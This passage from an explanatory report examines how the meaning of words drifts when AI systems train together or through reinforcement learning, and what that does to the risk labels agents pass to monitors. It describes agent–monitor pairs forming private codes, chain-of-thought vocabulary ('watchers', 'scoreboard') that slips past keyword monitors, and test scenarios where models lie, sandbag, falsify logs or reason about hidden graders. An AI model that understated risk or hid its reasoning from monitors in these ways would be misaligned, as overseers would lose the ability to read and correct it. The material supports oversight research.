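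Another experiment, by Lazaridou and colleagues, is especially close to the case of risk labels, which are all ordinary words from a fixed list. The speaker could choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture. At first, only the part of the speaker that chose the caption could learn from the game. The listener trained with it picked the right picture 88% of the time, and people did so 92% of the time. When the parts that process the pictures could also adapt, in both speaker and listener, the listener's score rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one round the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People could only guess, but the listener picked correctly. The two systems may have used the sentence to mean that Mike's hat was yellow, or just that the picture was dark. An agent and its monitor could similarly give LOW and MEDIUM a meaning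 of their own on borderline commands, where either label would look reasonable to an engineer.

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues had already used a frozen partner for this reason in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), which trained programs to negotiate over books, hats and balls. Updating both negotiators led the programs away from human language, so the researchers froze one, which imitated people, and trained the other against it, with a round of practice on human dialogues after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. The frozen partner preserved the meaning of the words, and the trained negotiator could bargain with people in English. It also learned to use that meaning to bluff, feigning interest in an item that was worth nothing to it so that it could later concede it.

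A frozen receiver may also have quirks that a sender can exploit. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) cite earlier evidence that a speaker can still drift by learning the statistical oddities of a fixed listener. In their own experiments, a speaker summarised a passage and a frozen listener used the summary to answer a question. When they penalised the speaker for length, its summaries became telegraphic fragments without words like "the" and "of". If a fixed monitor approved any command whose summary included the word "temporary", training against it could teach an agent to describe every command as temporary.

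### Orders in a strategy game

Jacob and colleagues tested whether their result extended beyond two probabilities using MiniRTS, a strategy game in which a player gathers resources, builds an army and attacks an opponent's base. The sender network takes the state of the game as input and issues an order, such as "attack with dragon". The receiver network takes the order and the state of the game as input and controls the units. The sender could choose only from the 500 most common orders in a collection of human games, so every order was a normal English phrase and only its meaning could drift.

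Both networks first imitated human players. The researchers then trained them together by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for anything else. Some pairs played under a single set of rules. In other runs, one receiver worked with three senders, each playing under different rules about which units were strong against which. The table gives win rates against a fixed group of opponents. The figures in brackets are for three times as much training under each set of rules.

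| Rules | After imitation only | One sender, one set of rules | Shared receiver, three sets of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.3% | 65.7% (86.9%) | 76.5% (90.6%) |
| Variant G | 11.6% | 73.0% (74.1%) | 75.7% (77.6%) |
| Variant H | 26.2% | 82.2% (91.4%) | 79.4% (83.5%) |
| Variant J | 14.6% | 87.2% (93.0%) | 91.2% (93.7%) |

These figures show that joint training taught the networks to win, but a pair with a private code could win just as often. So Jacob and colleagues paired receivers trained on the original game with unfamiliar senders. One sender had only imitated people, and the others had trained under different rules.

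| Unfamiliar sender | Receiver trained with one sender | Receiver shared by three senders |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated people, original rules | 48.4% (59.2%) | 60.7% (67.2%) |
| Trained on variant D | 74.8% (85.9%) | 88.3% (89.1%) |
| Trained on variant E | 57.5% (68.7%) | 72.9% (76.6%) |
| Trained on variant F | 73.2% (83.8%) | 87.3% (92.3%) |

The shared receiver did better with every unfamiliar sender, but it had an advantage because training with three senders gave it three times as many games. It is fairer to compare its ordinary results with the other receiver's bracketed results. When each receiver played with its own partners on the original rules, the one trained with a single sender won more often, 86.9% to 76.5%. With the sender that imitated people, it won slightly less often, 59.2% to 60.7%. A team that selected monitors by how well they worked with their training partner would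 have picked the one whose win rate fell more when the partner changed. Swapping partners is a general way to look for private meanings, but it doesn't measure drift exactly. A sender that only imitates people is also a weaker strategist, which must account for some of the drop.

The researchers also ordered each receiver to build particular units and recorded which units it built. For each type of unit ordered, the probabilities of building something else can add up to at most 1. Summed over all the types, they came to 2.98 for the receiver with a single sender and 1.98 for the shared receiver, so sharing reduced the mismatch by about a third. Because the comparison covers only receivers that had been through reinforcement learning, it doesn't show how much of the mismatch existed before that training.

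The word "swordman" was more prone to shift than others. Jacob and colleagues suggest this is because spearmen were slightly stronger overall in the original game. A receiver that misread "swordman" as "spearman" won a little more often, so training reinforced the mistake even though no one rewarded the receiver for changing the language. By the same reasoning, the risk label most likely to shift is one that a monitor gets more reward for misreading. For example, a monitor rewarded when tasks finish would benefit from treating some HIGH commands as MEDIUM.

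### Many tasks and one receiver

Jacob and colleagues also proved that sharing a receiver can eliminate drift in the two-state game. Suppose two agents report to the same monitor from different projects. In the first project, deleting files is dangerous and network access is safe, while in the second the reverse is true. The agents start as identical copies, and both mark deletions LOW and network access HIGH 70% of the time. The first agent therefore follows the ordinary meaning of the labels 30% of the time, and the second does so 70% of the time.

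The monitor starts at 0.6. At first it stays there, because the first agent pulls it away from the ordinary meaning exactly as hard as the second pulls it back. But because the monitor is above one half, both agents move towards the ordinary meaning. Soon their combined pull moves the monitor that way too, and all three end at the ordinary meaning. In this setup, a monitor that starts above one half never drifts away from the ordinary meaning, whatever the agents' shared starting habit.

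The two pulls cancel at the start, as the proof requires, only because the agents are identical and their tasks are exact opposites. If both agents followed the ordinary meaning 30% of the time in their own projects, both would pull the monitor the same way, and the equations would lead to the reversed code, just as they did with one agent. The labels are protected when different tasks reward different private codes. In the strategy game, changing the rules changed which units were strong, so misreading "swordman" presumably did not help in every version. If a company used one monitor for twenty projects that all rewarded agents for understating risk, the projects would all favor the same private code, and adding more of them would not help.

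### Copying a drifting system before it goes too far

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, based a different approach on research into how languages pass from one generation to the next. They copy the sender and receiver and train the copies, called the teachers, together on the task for a limited time. The teacher sender then writes example messages. The original sender, now the student, trains briefly to imitate them, and its receiver adjusts to it. The improved student becomes the starting point for the next round. Because the imitation is brief, the student should pick up the regular patterns in the teacher's language more easily than the oddities.

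They tested this on the French–English–German translation game. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. A good German score means the two programs are doing their task, and a good English score means their messages to each other are still close to what a person would write.

| Training | German (task) | English (messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 15.7 | 29.4 |
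| French–English program frozen | 22.0 | 29.4 |
| Both trained freely | 27.1 | 14.5 |
| Both trained, with a small weight on human translations | 27.4 | 19.2 |
| The same, with a medium weight | 27.4 | 29.7 |
| The same, with a large weight | 24.6 | 30.8 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 |

Seeded iterated learning gave the best German score and left the English score at its starting level. Freezing the sender kept its English unchanged but lowered the task score by about six points. Mixing in human translations worked nearly as well as seeded iterated learning at the right weight, but too small a weight allowed drift and too large a weight limited improvement on the task.

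The protection lasts only as long as the cycle continues. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle partway through and continued with ordinary joint training, the English score immediately began to fall sharply, while the German score kept improving. A developer would therefore have to keep using the method in every later round of joint training.

Rare words also remained unstable. When asked for a caption about a man climbing a rock wall, the system wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". This is worrying for risk labels, because HIGH is the rare label if only 2% of commands are dangerous.

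A more basic reason to doubt that imitation would protect labels is that it filters out only irregular language, and a wrong rule can be perfectly regular. If a teacher marked every command inside the project folder LOW, the student would learn that rule faster than the documented one. This fits the researchers' own trials, in which both the task and the language suffered when the teachers trained for too long in each round. The researchers attributed this to students copying a teacher that had already drifted.

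### Tying words to something outside the pair

In Lee and colleagues' translation game, training with no constraint on the English raised the German score from 16.3 to 24.5 but lowered the English score from 27.2 to 12.4. To keep the English intact, they added a reward for fluency, using a separate language model to score how natural each English message looked. With a model trained on Wikipedia articles, the English score recovered to 21.6.

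Rewarding two systems for fluent English doesn't stop the meaning of their messages from drifting. The researchers give the example of a pair that is rewarded for good English but could still use "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. A fluency reward would do nothing to keep risk labels from drifting, since LOW is as good an English word as HIGH.

So the researchers also used pictures. Each French caption came with a photograph, and a program trained on human captions scored how well the English message matched the photograph. Adding this score raised the English result from 21.6 to 23.7 and the German from 26.9 to 27.9. With a fluency judge trained on image captions, the English result reached 26.2, close to where it began. They saw no substitutions like "punk" for "child" in the systems that used both fluency and pictures.

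The picture-matching program works much like the fixed receiver in the two-number model. It learned from people, it doesn't adapt to the pair, and its judgement affects the reward. Human translations used in training do a similar job. For risk labels, a developer could run a sample of commands in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where they can do no harm, and reward the agent when its labels match what the commands did. Engineers could also label a sample by hand. Either method would protect the labels only for the kinds of command in the sample. A sandbox with no customers, for instance, might not reveal the harm from deleting the last copy of a customer's records.

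### Language models that train together

The experiments on shared receivers, seeded iterated learning and pictures all used small, specialised networks, so they provide little direct evidence of how well the remedies would work on current language models. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) provides more relevant evidence because it started from a general language model. Its models play a version of the game Among Us, in which crewmates have to work out which player is an imposter. A crewmate earns a reward for a message that makes the other crewmates more confident about the true imposter. The crewmates also train as listeners by predicting who the imposter is after each message. This training doubled their win rate compared with standard reinforcement learning.

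Training checks the listeners' predictions against who the imposter actually is, but it doesn't check whether the crewmates' words keep their usual meanings. Crewmates with a private code could identify the imposter just as well as crewmates speaking English. Sarkar and colleagues therefore also had to constrain the models to stay close to natural language, and the models drifted away from it when the constraint was too weak.

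Such constraints may limit what a model can learn. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved that whatever limit a developer sets on a model's distance from human language, a looser limit allows a higher expected reward. They have not yet tested this in an experiment, and the proof doesn't establish the size of the gain, which could be tiny. Their measure of distance covers the model's final answers as well as the text leading up to them, so a model that only became more consistent in giving the right answer would count as having moved away from human language. The result therefore doesn't show that a developer has to give up any reward to keep HIGH meaning dangerous. In the two-number game, the ordinary code and the reversed code earn exactly the same reward.

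## How words drift in reasoning models and agent communities

When two systems train together, each adapts to the other's use of words, but a reasoning model usually trains alone. It writes a chain of thought, gives an answer, and earns a reward if a program finds the answer correct. Nobody has to understand the chain of thought for the model to earn the reward, so nothing directly rewards it for using words in the ordinary way.

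Overseers often treat words in a chain of thought as labels, even though they aren't. A monitoring program may search the text for "grader" or "test" to check whether the model suspects that someone is evaluating it. Kou and colleagues point out that other methods count words like "wait" as signs of doubt. If training leads a model to call the grader "the scoreboard", a search for "grader" finds nothing. The same training also adjusts the parameters that produce the model's risk labels, so it could change how the model uses HIGH too.

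It is hard to say how likely that is. Labels may drift less than words in the chain of thought, which have no stated definitions. The prompt restates the definition of HIGH each time, and the model can't replace the word with one of its own. But the harness acts on labels, so training can directly reward the model for using them differently, for instance when HIGH would have stopped a task that earns points. The researchers who measured drift in free text did not follow a fixed set of labels through training, so their results are only indirect evidence about labels.

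### "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "Redwood"

The best-documented case is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, studied its vocabulary that year in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They compared each word's frequency in o3's chain of thought with its frequency in general web text, and looked for extreme outliers. These included "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow", and "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common as on the web.

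Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined what some of o3's words referred to in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog. *Metagaming* is their term for reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor the model, beyond anything the scenario describes. If a scenario involves a game with a scoreboard, "scoreboard" can refer to the one in the game or to a hidden system that the model supposes is scoring its answers.

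The researchers took versions of the model saved during reinforcement learning aimed at improving its capabilities, before any safety training, and ran them through five test scenarios. In these, the model could lie about its answers to a survey on power-seeking, do badly on purpose in a quiz, falsify a log, claim to have finished an impossible coding task, or cheat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each version, they recorded how often "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" referred to something outside the scenario. Early versions rarely used these words, but later ones used them more often, and a larger share of those uses referred to something outside the scenario.

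Schoen and Nitishinskaya concluded that the words had changed meaning. Part of the shift may be a change of subject, because the model also reasoned about graders more often as training went on. A word could be used more often in connection with graders without losing its older sense. To separate the two explanations, one could check whether, within passages about graders, later versions of the model write "scoreboard" where earlier versions wrote "grader".

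Finding these terms took extensive manual review. A comparison with web text picks out "disclaim", which is strange wherever it appears, but it can easily miss an ordinary word like "watchers" that now refers to something new. It would help even less with a label like HIGH, which the model has to output whether or not its meaning has changed.

The name "Redwood" changed in a looser way. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. In the five scenarios, the model wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", generally in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. The evaluation organisation METR noted that GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, sometimes correctly inferred that it was being evaluated but wrongly attributed the evaluation to organisations such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya comment that this may not be a mistake, because the model seems to use the name "for nearly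 anything AI Safety or evaluation related". The word might be quite informative as a sign that the model suspects a test, but someone who took each mention as a claim about who wrote the test would often be misled.

Suspicion about graders can't explain all of o3's odd vocabulary. The show notes for *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a 2026 interview with Schoen on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, report that words like "vantage" and "illusions" multiplied even faster on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, than on alignment tests. Their meanings varied with context and never became fixed. Schoen's best guess is that they resemble the shorthand in a person's private notes, not a deliberate attempt to hide anything.

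Some of the words may hardly mean anything. In the published transcripts of one test, 100 of the 114 occurrences of "marinade" came in the same phrase, "they parted disclaim marinade", which looks more like a verbal habit than a way of expressing a thought. Yet "disclaim" and "overshadow" also occur in sentences where a reader can work out roughly what they mean.

An unstable vocabulary is in one way worse for an overseer than the reversed code in Lewis's game. An overseer who discovers that HIGH means safe can read it that way from then on. But if HIGH means "dangerous" in one project and "somebody may be checking this" in another, the overseer has to know which meaning applies before they can use the label.

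### Does drift happen by default?

Schoen has argued, citing o3 as evidence, that when training rewards only outcomes, words will drift from their usual meanings unless developers prevent it. He does not claim that models invent a new language. He also distinguishes drift from the garbled repetitions in the released version of o3, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", which he attributes mostly to later safety training. He thinks other models write more readable reasoning because their developers trained them on tidy examples or let a grader see the chain of thought, sometimes by accident.

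DeepSeek's R1-Zero is probably his best example from another company. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked-out reasoning, and reported that its text was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. Sullivan and Koller note that a penalty for mixing languages made the text easier to read but lowered performance. DeepSeek then used examples of readable reasoning, among other measures, to produce the better-known R1.

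Critics think o3 is an outlier. Many other companies' models, including some that are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning, reason in language much closer to ordinary English. The critics expect drift to depend on details such as what reasoning a model saw before reinforcement learning began and whether the training process worked properly. If OpenAI used o3's transcripts to train its later models before reinforcement learning, those models would have inherited their odd words from o3, and the words would not be new evidence of drift.

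One critic examined the shorthand of DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training slightly penalises long chains of thought. In a puzzle about animals, the model abbreviated "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", although each full word takes one token and each abbreviation takes two. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out. If training had shaped the shorthand to save tokens, it should have used fewer than the full words. The model also replaced some Chinese characters with wrong ones that have the same pronunciation, a mistake people make when they type Chinese by sound. It was apparently imitating people's hurried notes. This is good evidence about where the shorthand came from, but it doesn't settle the argument about meaning, since "Dg" still means dog.

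The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist raised a more basic objection, that no model could count against Schoen's view if unreadable reasoning supports it and readable reasoning only shows that the developer intervened. Intervention also doesn't always make text more readable. When OpenAI trained o3's chain of thought directly during safety training, the repetitions got worse. But the critics face a similar problem, because "a good starting point" can explain any readable model just as easily, and companies seldom disclose enough about their training for outsiders to check.

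A disagreement over DeepSeek-R1 shows how easily other causes can look like drift. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models and reported that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often lapsed into nonsense before giving a coherent answer. nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, repeated the R1 experiment with Jose's code but a different hosting company. In both versions, the model answered each of 100 GPQA questions three times, without multiple-choice options, and GPT-4o scored how hard the reasoning was to read.

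The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to about 2.3. Jose had reported scores above 7 for 29.4% of the chains of thought, but in the new run none scored above 5. The model also gave fewer wrong answers, with the share falling from 78% to 48% on the questions that had the least readable reasoning in the original data. The first company had probably set the model up badly, and Jose accepted that this had contaminated the original results.

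Jose still thinks other evidence supports Schoen's claims. R1 was not a very good test of them, because its developers had already tried to make it readable, so both sides could expect readable text. R1-Zero would be a more informative test, but the new run did not include it. If a model that writes readable text on one server can produce nonsense on another, an engineer who sees strange risk labels should check the installation before blaming the training.

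A better test would start from several pretrained models that had seen different kinds of reasoning. Researchers would train each one with rewards only for correct answers, hide the chain of thought from every grader, and track how the model used selected words across its saved versions. Schoen would be right about the default if the words changed meaning in nearly all the runs, and the critics would be right if this happened only from certain starting points or under certain training recipes. Repeating some runs with readable examples mixed in would show how much the countermeasures help.

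Openly documented models already provide a little of this evidence. OLMo-3 used the word "wait" before reinforcement learning, so Kou and colleagues could compare how different training recipes affected its use from the same starting model. Under the developers' published recipe, its rate rose from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0 per 1,000 tokens and ended at 12.4. A simpler recipe, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, did not multiply its use. The critics' emphasis on details looks right here, although one might expect a word's use to change more without that penalty.

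In Kou and colleagues' test with planted errors, the published recipe also made the model more likely to say "wait" after an error, though it said "wait" more readily in general too. This supports Schoen's more modest claim that reinforcement learning can change how a model other than o3 uses a word. It also shows that such a change can make the word more informative, though someone who relied on its old error rates would misread it.

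When Kou and colleagues used a language model to judge how often other models revised their reasoning, its judgments showed trends opposite to those in human labels. This is a reason for caution about the evidence on readability, much of which comes from automated judges. GPT-4o graded both R1 experiments, for example, and readers have told Jose that it gave poor scores to some reasoning that was merely difficult to follow.

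Evidence from OpenAI's newer models has not settled the dispute. METR's excerpts from GPT-5 contain several of o3's odd words, although its reasoning is generally more readable. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 0.55% of its reasoning tokens in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Apollo found that these words often made sense in context and were more common when the model was stuck in a repetitive loop. Yet OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b did not use o3's special vocabulary at all. OpenAI has seen more metagaming, or reasoning about graders, in newer training runs, but this does not directly measure changes in words.

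Sullivan and Koller cite a 2026 study that found unreadable passages in the reasoning of leading models outside OpenAI. They also mention "Claudish", a nickname for the idiosyncratic style of Anthropic's Claude models. In their example, a translation tool turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge". But programmers already used "land" for merging code, so the model may have picked up this slang from people.

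Readable reasoning may not be reassuring. Schoen told The Cognitive Revolution that he considers messy reasoning a better sign than polished reasoning, because polish suggests that training has put pressure on how the text looks. A model under that pressure could learn to write acceptable explanations for whatever it was going to do anyway. This suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't help an overseer much, because messy reasoning could also come from drift or a badly configured server.

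### What the proofs about drift establish

Sullivan and Koller approached the question mathematically. They define a model's language drift as the average distance between what people would write in response to a prompt and what the model writes. "What people would write" is a probability for every possible combination of a chain of thought z and an answer y. If P(z, y | x) is that probability for a prompt x, and π(z, y | x) is the model's, then

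drift = average over prompts x of Σ P(z, y | x) · ln [P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x)]

where the sum runs over all combinations of z and y. This is a standard measure called the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. It is zero if the model writes each combination exactly as often as people do, and it becomes very large if the model almost never writes something that people write fairly often. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because nobody knows P, but it can still appear in proofs.

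The first theorem is that rewarding a model only for correct answers allows unlimited drift. The proof constructs an extreme model that answers each question by writing the chain of thought people would be least likely to write, then the most likely correct answer. Mixing more and more of this model into the original increases the drift without limit but never lowers the reward, because the reward depends only on the final answer.

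As Sullivan and Koller acknowledge, this shows only what the reward allows, and training may not produce it. They cite earlier work suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

According to the second theorem, drift has a limit if the model trains by imitating a fixed set of examples. Each saved version has to fit the examples at least as well as the one before, so the model can't stop writing the kind of text they contain. The limit depends on the examples and could be very high. If the examples labeled harmless commands HIGH, a model could learn to use the label that way perfectly without exceeding the limit.

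The third theorem, that loosening a cap on drift always allows a higher expected reward, has the most worrying interpretation. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers must accept more and more language drift to keep improving their models in this way, which makes the chain of thought harder to monitor.

The conclusion depends on what the measure counts as language. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and people get it right 60% of the time. A model writes the same chains of thought as people, equally often, and differs only in how often it then answers correctly.

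| Model's correct answers | Drift |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.31 |
| 99% | 1.18 |
| 99.99% | 3.01 |
| 100% | Infinite |

The drift comes entirely from the model not giving wrong answers that people would have given. No word in the chain of thought has changed its meaning or become more common. The proof works the same way, because the best possible model gives only the most likely answer, and this alone makes its drift infinite.

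Sullivan and Koller recognize that the theorem can hold when the chain of thought stays the same, but they argue that this is still language drift. They say that if a model reasons as people do on a problem most people get wrong, and then answers correctly, it must be attaching right answers to mistaken reasoning, so the reasoning would have come to mean something else.

But the model could reason like the few people who get the problem right. The proof assumes that every possible text has some probability in human language, including a clear and correct solution. A model that always wrote that solution would use every word in its ordinary sense, yet its drift would still be infinite because it never repeated the common mistakes. Even when mistaken reasoning precedes a right answer, the words may have kept their meaning, because the model may have worked out the answer without relying on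 what it wrote.

The third theorem therefore doesn't show that words must change their meaning for models to improve. By the same measure, an agent would be drifting away from human language if its risk labels became more accurate than an engineer's, even though the engineer presumably wanted that accuracy. DeepSeek lost performance when it penalised mixed languages, which fits the theorem, but Sullivan and Koller themselves doubt that mixing languages is drift, since bilingual people do it all the time.

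### Thirty small training runs

Sullivan and Koller also ran an experiment that offers more direct evidence about the text. They trained three small pretrained models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, either by imitation of worked solutions or by reinforcement learning with a reward for the right answer. They ran each combination of model and method five times, for a total of 30 runs.

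To measure how readable the results were, they cut each chain of thought off at ten points, from the beginning to nine-tenths of the way through. Three other models saw the partial text without the question and tried to guess the answer the first model would give, whether or not it was correct. In a variation, the readers were the other four runs of the same model with the same training method. The table gives the difference between the two methods, and a negative number means the text was harder to follow after reinforcement learning.

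| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Correct after imitation | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Readability to other models | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Same, at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Readability to the other four runs | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Same, at similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

Sullivan and Koller attribute the pattern to how new the task was to each model. Before training, Qwen reached the right answer in about 61% of cases, but it often kept writing more questions and answers, and only its last answer counted. Much of what it had to learn was when to stop. Llama and Gemma reached the right answer in only 8% and 3% of cases, so they had to develop new behaviour, and their language drifted as a side effect.

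The runs also drifted in different directions. Llama and Gemma models that started out identical and practised the same problems were worse at following one another's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after imitation. A developer therefore can't assume that a monitor will understand an agent's words just because both had the same training. The small models that Feng and colleagues trained also admitted failure at very different rates despite identical training.

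One of Llama's answers shows how a phrase can change its reference. In the problem, a man adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer who charges $100, less a 30% discount. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote that "the cost of the dog" was $100, subtracted the discount, and correctly gave $70 as the cost of the grooming. The problem doesn't mention the price of the dog, but someone who read only the middle of the working would think the man had bought it for $100. This could be a single slip, though, and nobody counted how regularly the model used the phrase this way.

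The readability scores are less direct evidence of changed meanings. They depend on how early a reader can guess the answer from the working, so a model that sets out every quantity before calculating anything will score badly even if each sentence is clear. Imitation also had an advantage, because models in those runs learned to copy solutions written in a common style, which should make their working easy for one another to read. The runs with reinforcement learning had no shared text to copy.

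The explanation about new tasks rests on three models, and the task was familiar only to Qwen. Qwen was also the largest and most accurate model and came from a different company. Any of these differences might account for its results. If the explanation is right, it suggests that the labels at greatest risk are the ones an agent attaches to unfamiliar kinds of work, while a LOW label on a command that lists a folder should be fairly safe.

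Sullivan and Koller tested whether the models were using their chains of thought by replacing each one with text of similar length from a different problem. The models then became much less likely to give their original answers, so the words that other readers found hard to follow were still helping the model that wrote them.

### A forum where every member is an agent

Language can also change in a group of models whose parameters stay fixed. In *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied MoltBook, an online forum for AI agents where more than 170,000 had registered. The agents read and reply to one another's posts, but nothing on the forum alters the underlying models.

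New words spread quickly on MoltBook. At least 521 agents used "crustafarian", a name for followers of a religion that agents had founded there, and the word reached more than 80 of the forum's communities. To find out whether words that spread like this also acquire a stable meaning, Lin and colleagues compared eight weeks of MoltBook with matching periods from eight Reddit communities and with 19 years of posts from PTT, a Taiwanese discussion board.

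For each period, they trained a small program to represent every word as a list of numbers, based on the words that appeared near it. A word's drift is how far its numbers moved from one period to the next. They also found each word's 25 nearest neighbours, the words with the most similar numbers, and measured how much this set overlapped between consecutive periods.

| | MoltBook | Reddit | PTT |
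|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | Week | Week | Month |
| Average drift | 0.226 | 0.120 | 0.111 |
| Overlap of neighbours | 0.268 | 0.384 | 0.332 |

MoltBook's words drifted about twice as much as words on the human forums. A word on MoltBook kept about 11 of its 25 neighbours from one week to the next (an overlap of 0.268), compared with about 14 on Reddit. For example, the neighbours of "moltspay" were at first other words for payment systems and later the names of unrelated programming tools, although agents kept using the word. On PTT, an insult that translates as "disgusting man" also changed neighbours, but its new neighbours were still insults.

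Lin and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for why words drifted more on MoltBook than on Reddit. Language and time interval didn't explain it, because Reddit is in English, like most of MoltBook, and they divided both into weeks. Subject matter didn't explain it either. Drift ranged from 0.055 to 0.100 in individual Reddit communities, including four that discussed topics also common on MoltBook, such as cryptocurrency and AI. In MoltBook's 20 communities, it ranged from 0.172 to 0.235. The researchers could identify the underlying model for only about a third of the agents they checked, but no single family of models seemed to be responsible.

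The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. With a different method, which compares words in individual sentences, MoltBook scored only about 15% higher than Reddit on the words that had drifted most (0.093 against 0.081). Chirper, an older forum for agents that ran on ChatGPT, had an average drift of 0.135, not far above Reddit's 0.120, although its words kept fewer of their neighbours than MoltBook's did.

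Some of the apparent change over time may come from inconsistent usage within each period. When Lin and colleagues put the periods in random order, average drift was still 0.101 on MoltBook, compared with 0.017 on PTT. If we subtract these figures as a rough baseline, MoltBook's drift is about 1.3 times PTT's instead of twice. Agents that used a word in many different ways every week would produce this kind of result even if the word's meaning did not change over time.

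The researchers put most weight on another measure, whether a word that changes a lot in one period also tends to change a lot in the next. The pattern was clear on Reddit and PTT, where the correlations averaged 0.313 and 0.622. On MoltBook the correlation was 0.167, similar to the values produced by shuffling the weeks. The researchers suggest that people carry a shared history of each word from one conversation to the next, while agents with fixed parameters start again from what they learned in training.

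Eight weeks is too short to establish this, because it gives only seven changes per word. When Lin and colleagues drew eight-week samples from a year of Reddit posts, the average correlation fell to 0.021, lower than MoltBook's. Their estimate for MoltBook is therefore not unusually low for such a short series.

The forum's age is another difficulty, because those eight weeks were its entire history, whereas Reddit and PTT had had years to settle their conventions. As a check, the researchers analysed the first eight weeks of a new Reddit community about programming with AI. Its correlation was only 0.082, but shuffling the weeks showed that their order mattered, which was not true of MoltBook. Its average drift was 0.461, about twice MoltBook's. Lin and colleagues dismiss that figure as unreliable because the community produced so little text, growing from 25 posts and comments in its first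 week to 644 in its sixth. They may well be right, but they then have no usable measure of drift for any young human forum.

Like the agents on MoltBook, a company's agents that pass risk labels to one another wouldn't learn permanently from their exchanges. They might use HIGH differently from week to week as the surrounding conversation changed, even if nobody retrained them. But the company could define HIGH in every agent's prompt, whereas the MoltBook agents had no shared definition of "crustafarian" in theirs.

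## What vague boundaries do to a label

A company can put a definition of HIGH in every agent's prompt, but the definition may still leave many cases open. OpenHands reserves the level for commands with "significant security impact". Wiping a production database clearly qualifies, and deleting a scratch file clearly doesn't. Two careful engineers might agree on every fact about a command in between, such as deleting a month of debugging logs, and still label it differently.

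A term is *vague* if it has *borderline cases*. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a man who is 180 cm tall. Someone could measure him exactly and still not know whether to call him tall.

Vague words lead to an ancient puzzle called the *sorites*, after the Greek word for a heap. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) sets it out, one grain of wheat doesn't make a heap. If one grain doesn't, then two don't, and if two don't, then three don't, and so on up to a million grains. The same reasoning applies to a risk label. Deleting one temporary file is LOW, and if deleting some number of files is LOW, so is deleting one more, so deleting a million files is LOW. Each step looks right because one file seems too small a difference to change the level. Philosophers call this insensitivity of vague words to small differences *tolerance*.

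In a version called the *forced march*, a speaker must classify each case in the series in turn. An agent could end up in a similar position if it reads its own earlier labels and tries to stay consistent with them. It might mark deleting one folder as LOW, then deleting a slightly more important one, and eventually deleting a customer's records, without ever making a large change in how it used the label.

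Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning fails. *Epistemicists* think that "heap" has an exact boundary that nobody can find. They admit that this sounds implausible, but it fits a language model that always outputs its highest-scoring label, because the model's parameters fix an exact boundary that nobody can read off them. *Supervaluationists* count a statement as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the line. This standard is sensible for grading risk labels, because it counts a label as an error only if no reasonable reading of the definition allows it.

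Vagueness is easy to confuse with ambiguity, uncertainty and coarseness. "Bat" is ambiguous because it has two unrelated meanings, and HIGH is ambiguous if it can mean either "dangerous" or "stop and ask". An agent that doesn't know whether a folder has a backup is uncertain, and it can find out by looking. Looking doesn't settle a truly borderline case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an *absolute* borderline case. A scale is coarse if it puts many different cases under one label, but its boundaries can still be sharp. If LOW means a chance of harm below 5%, MEDIUM means 5% to 20% and HIGH means more than 20%, then 6% and 19% get the same label, but no probability is a borderline case.

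### Lipman's argument for sharp boundaries

In *Why is Language Vague?*, the economist Barton Lipman (2025) asked why people leave words like "tall" vague when they could agree on a precise meaning, such as "over 6 foot 2". He wrote the first version in 1999, and the abstract still reads, in full, "I don't know." His argument uses a signalling game in which the sender and receiver want the same outcome. Conflicting incentives can make labels coarser, as in Crawford and Sobel's game, but people also speak vaguely to friends. Lipman's argument runs as follows, with an agent and its overseer as the players.

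1. If the agent follows a fixed rule that gives each level of risk one label, every label stands for a definite set of cases. A vague code must therefore be one in which the agent sometimes uses one label and sometimes another for the same risk.
2. An agent that varies its labels like this is in effect choosing at random among several fixed rules. Its average payoff is the average of what those rules would earn with the same overseer.
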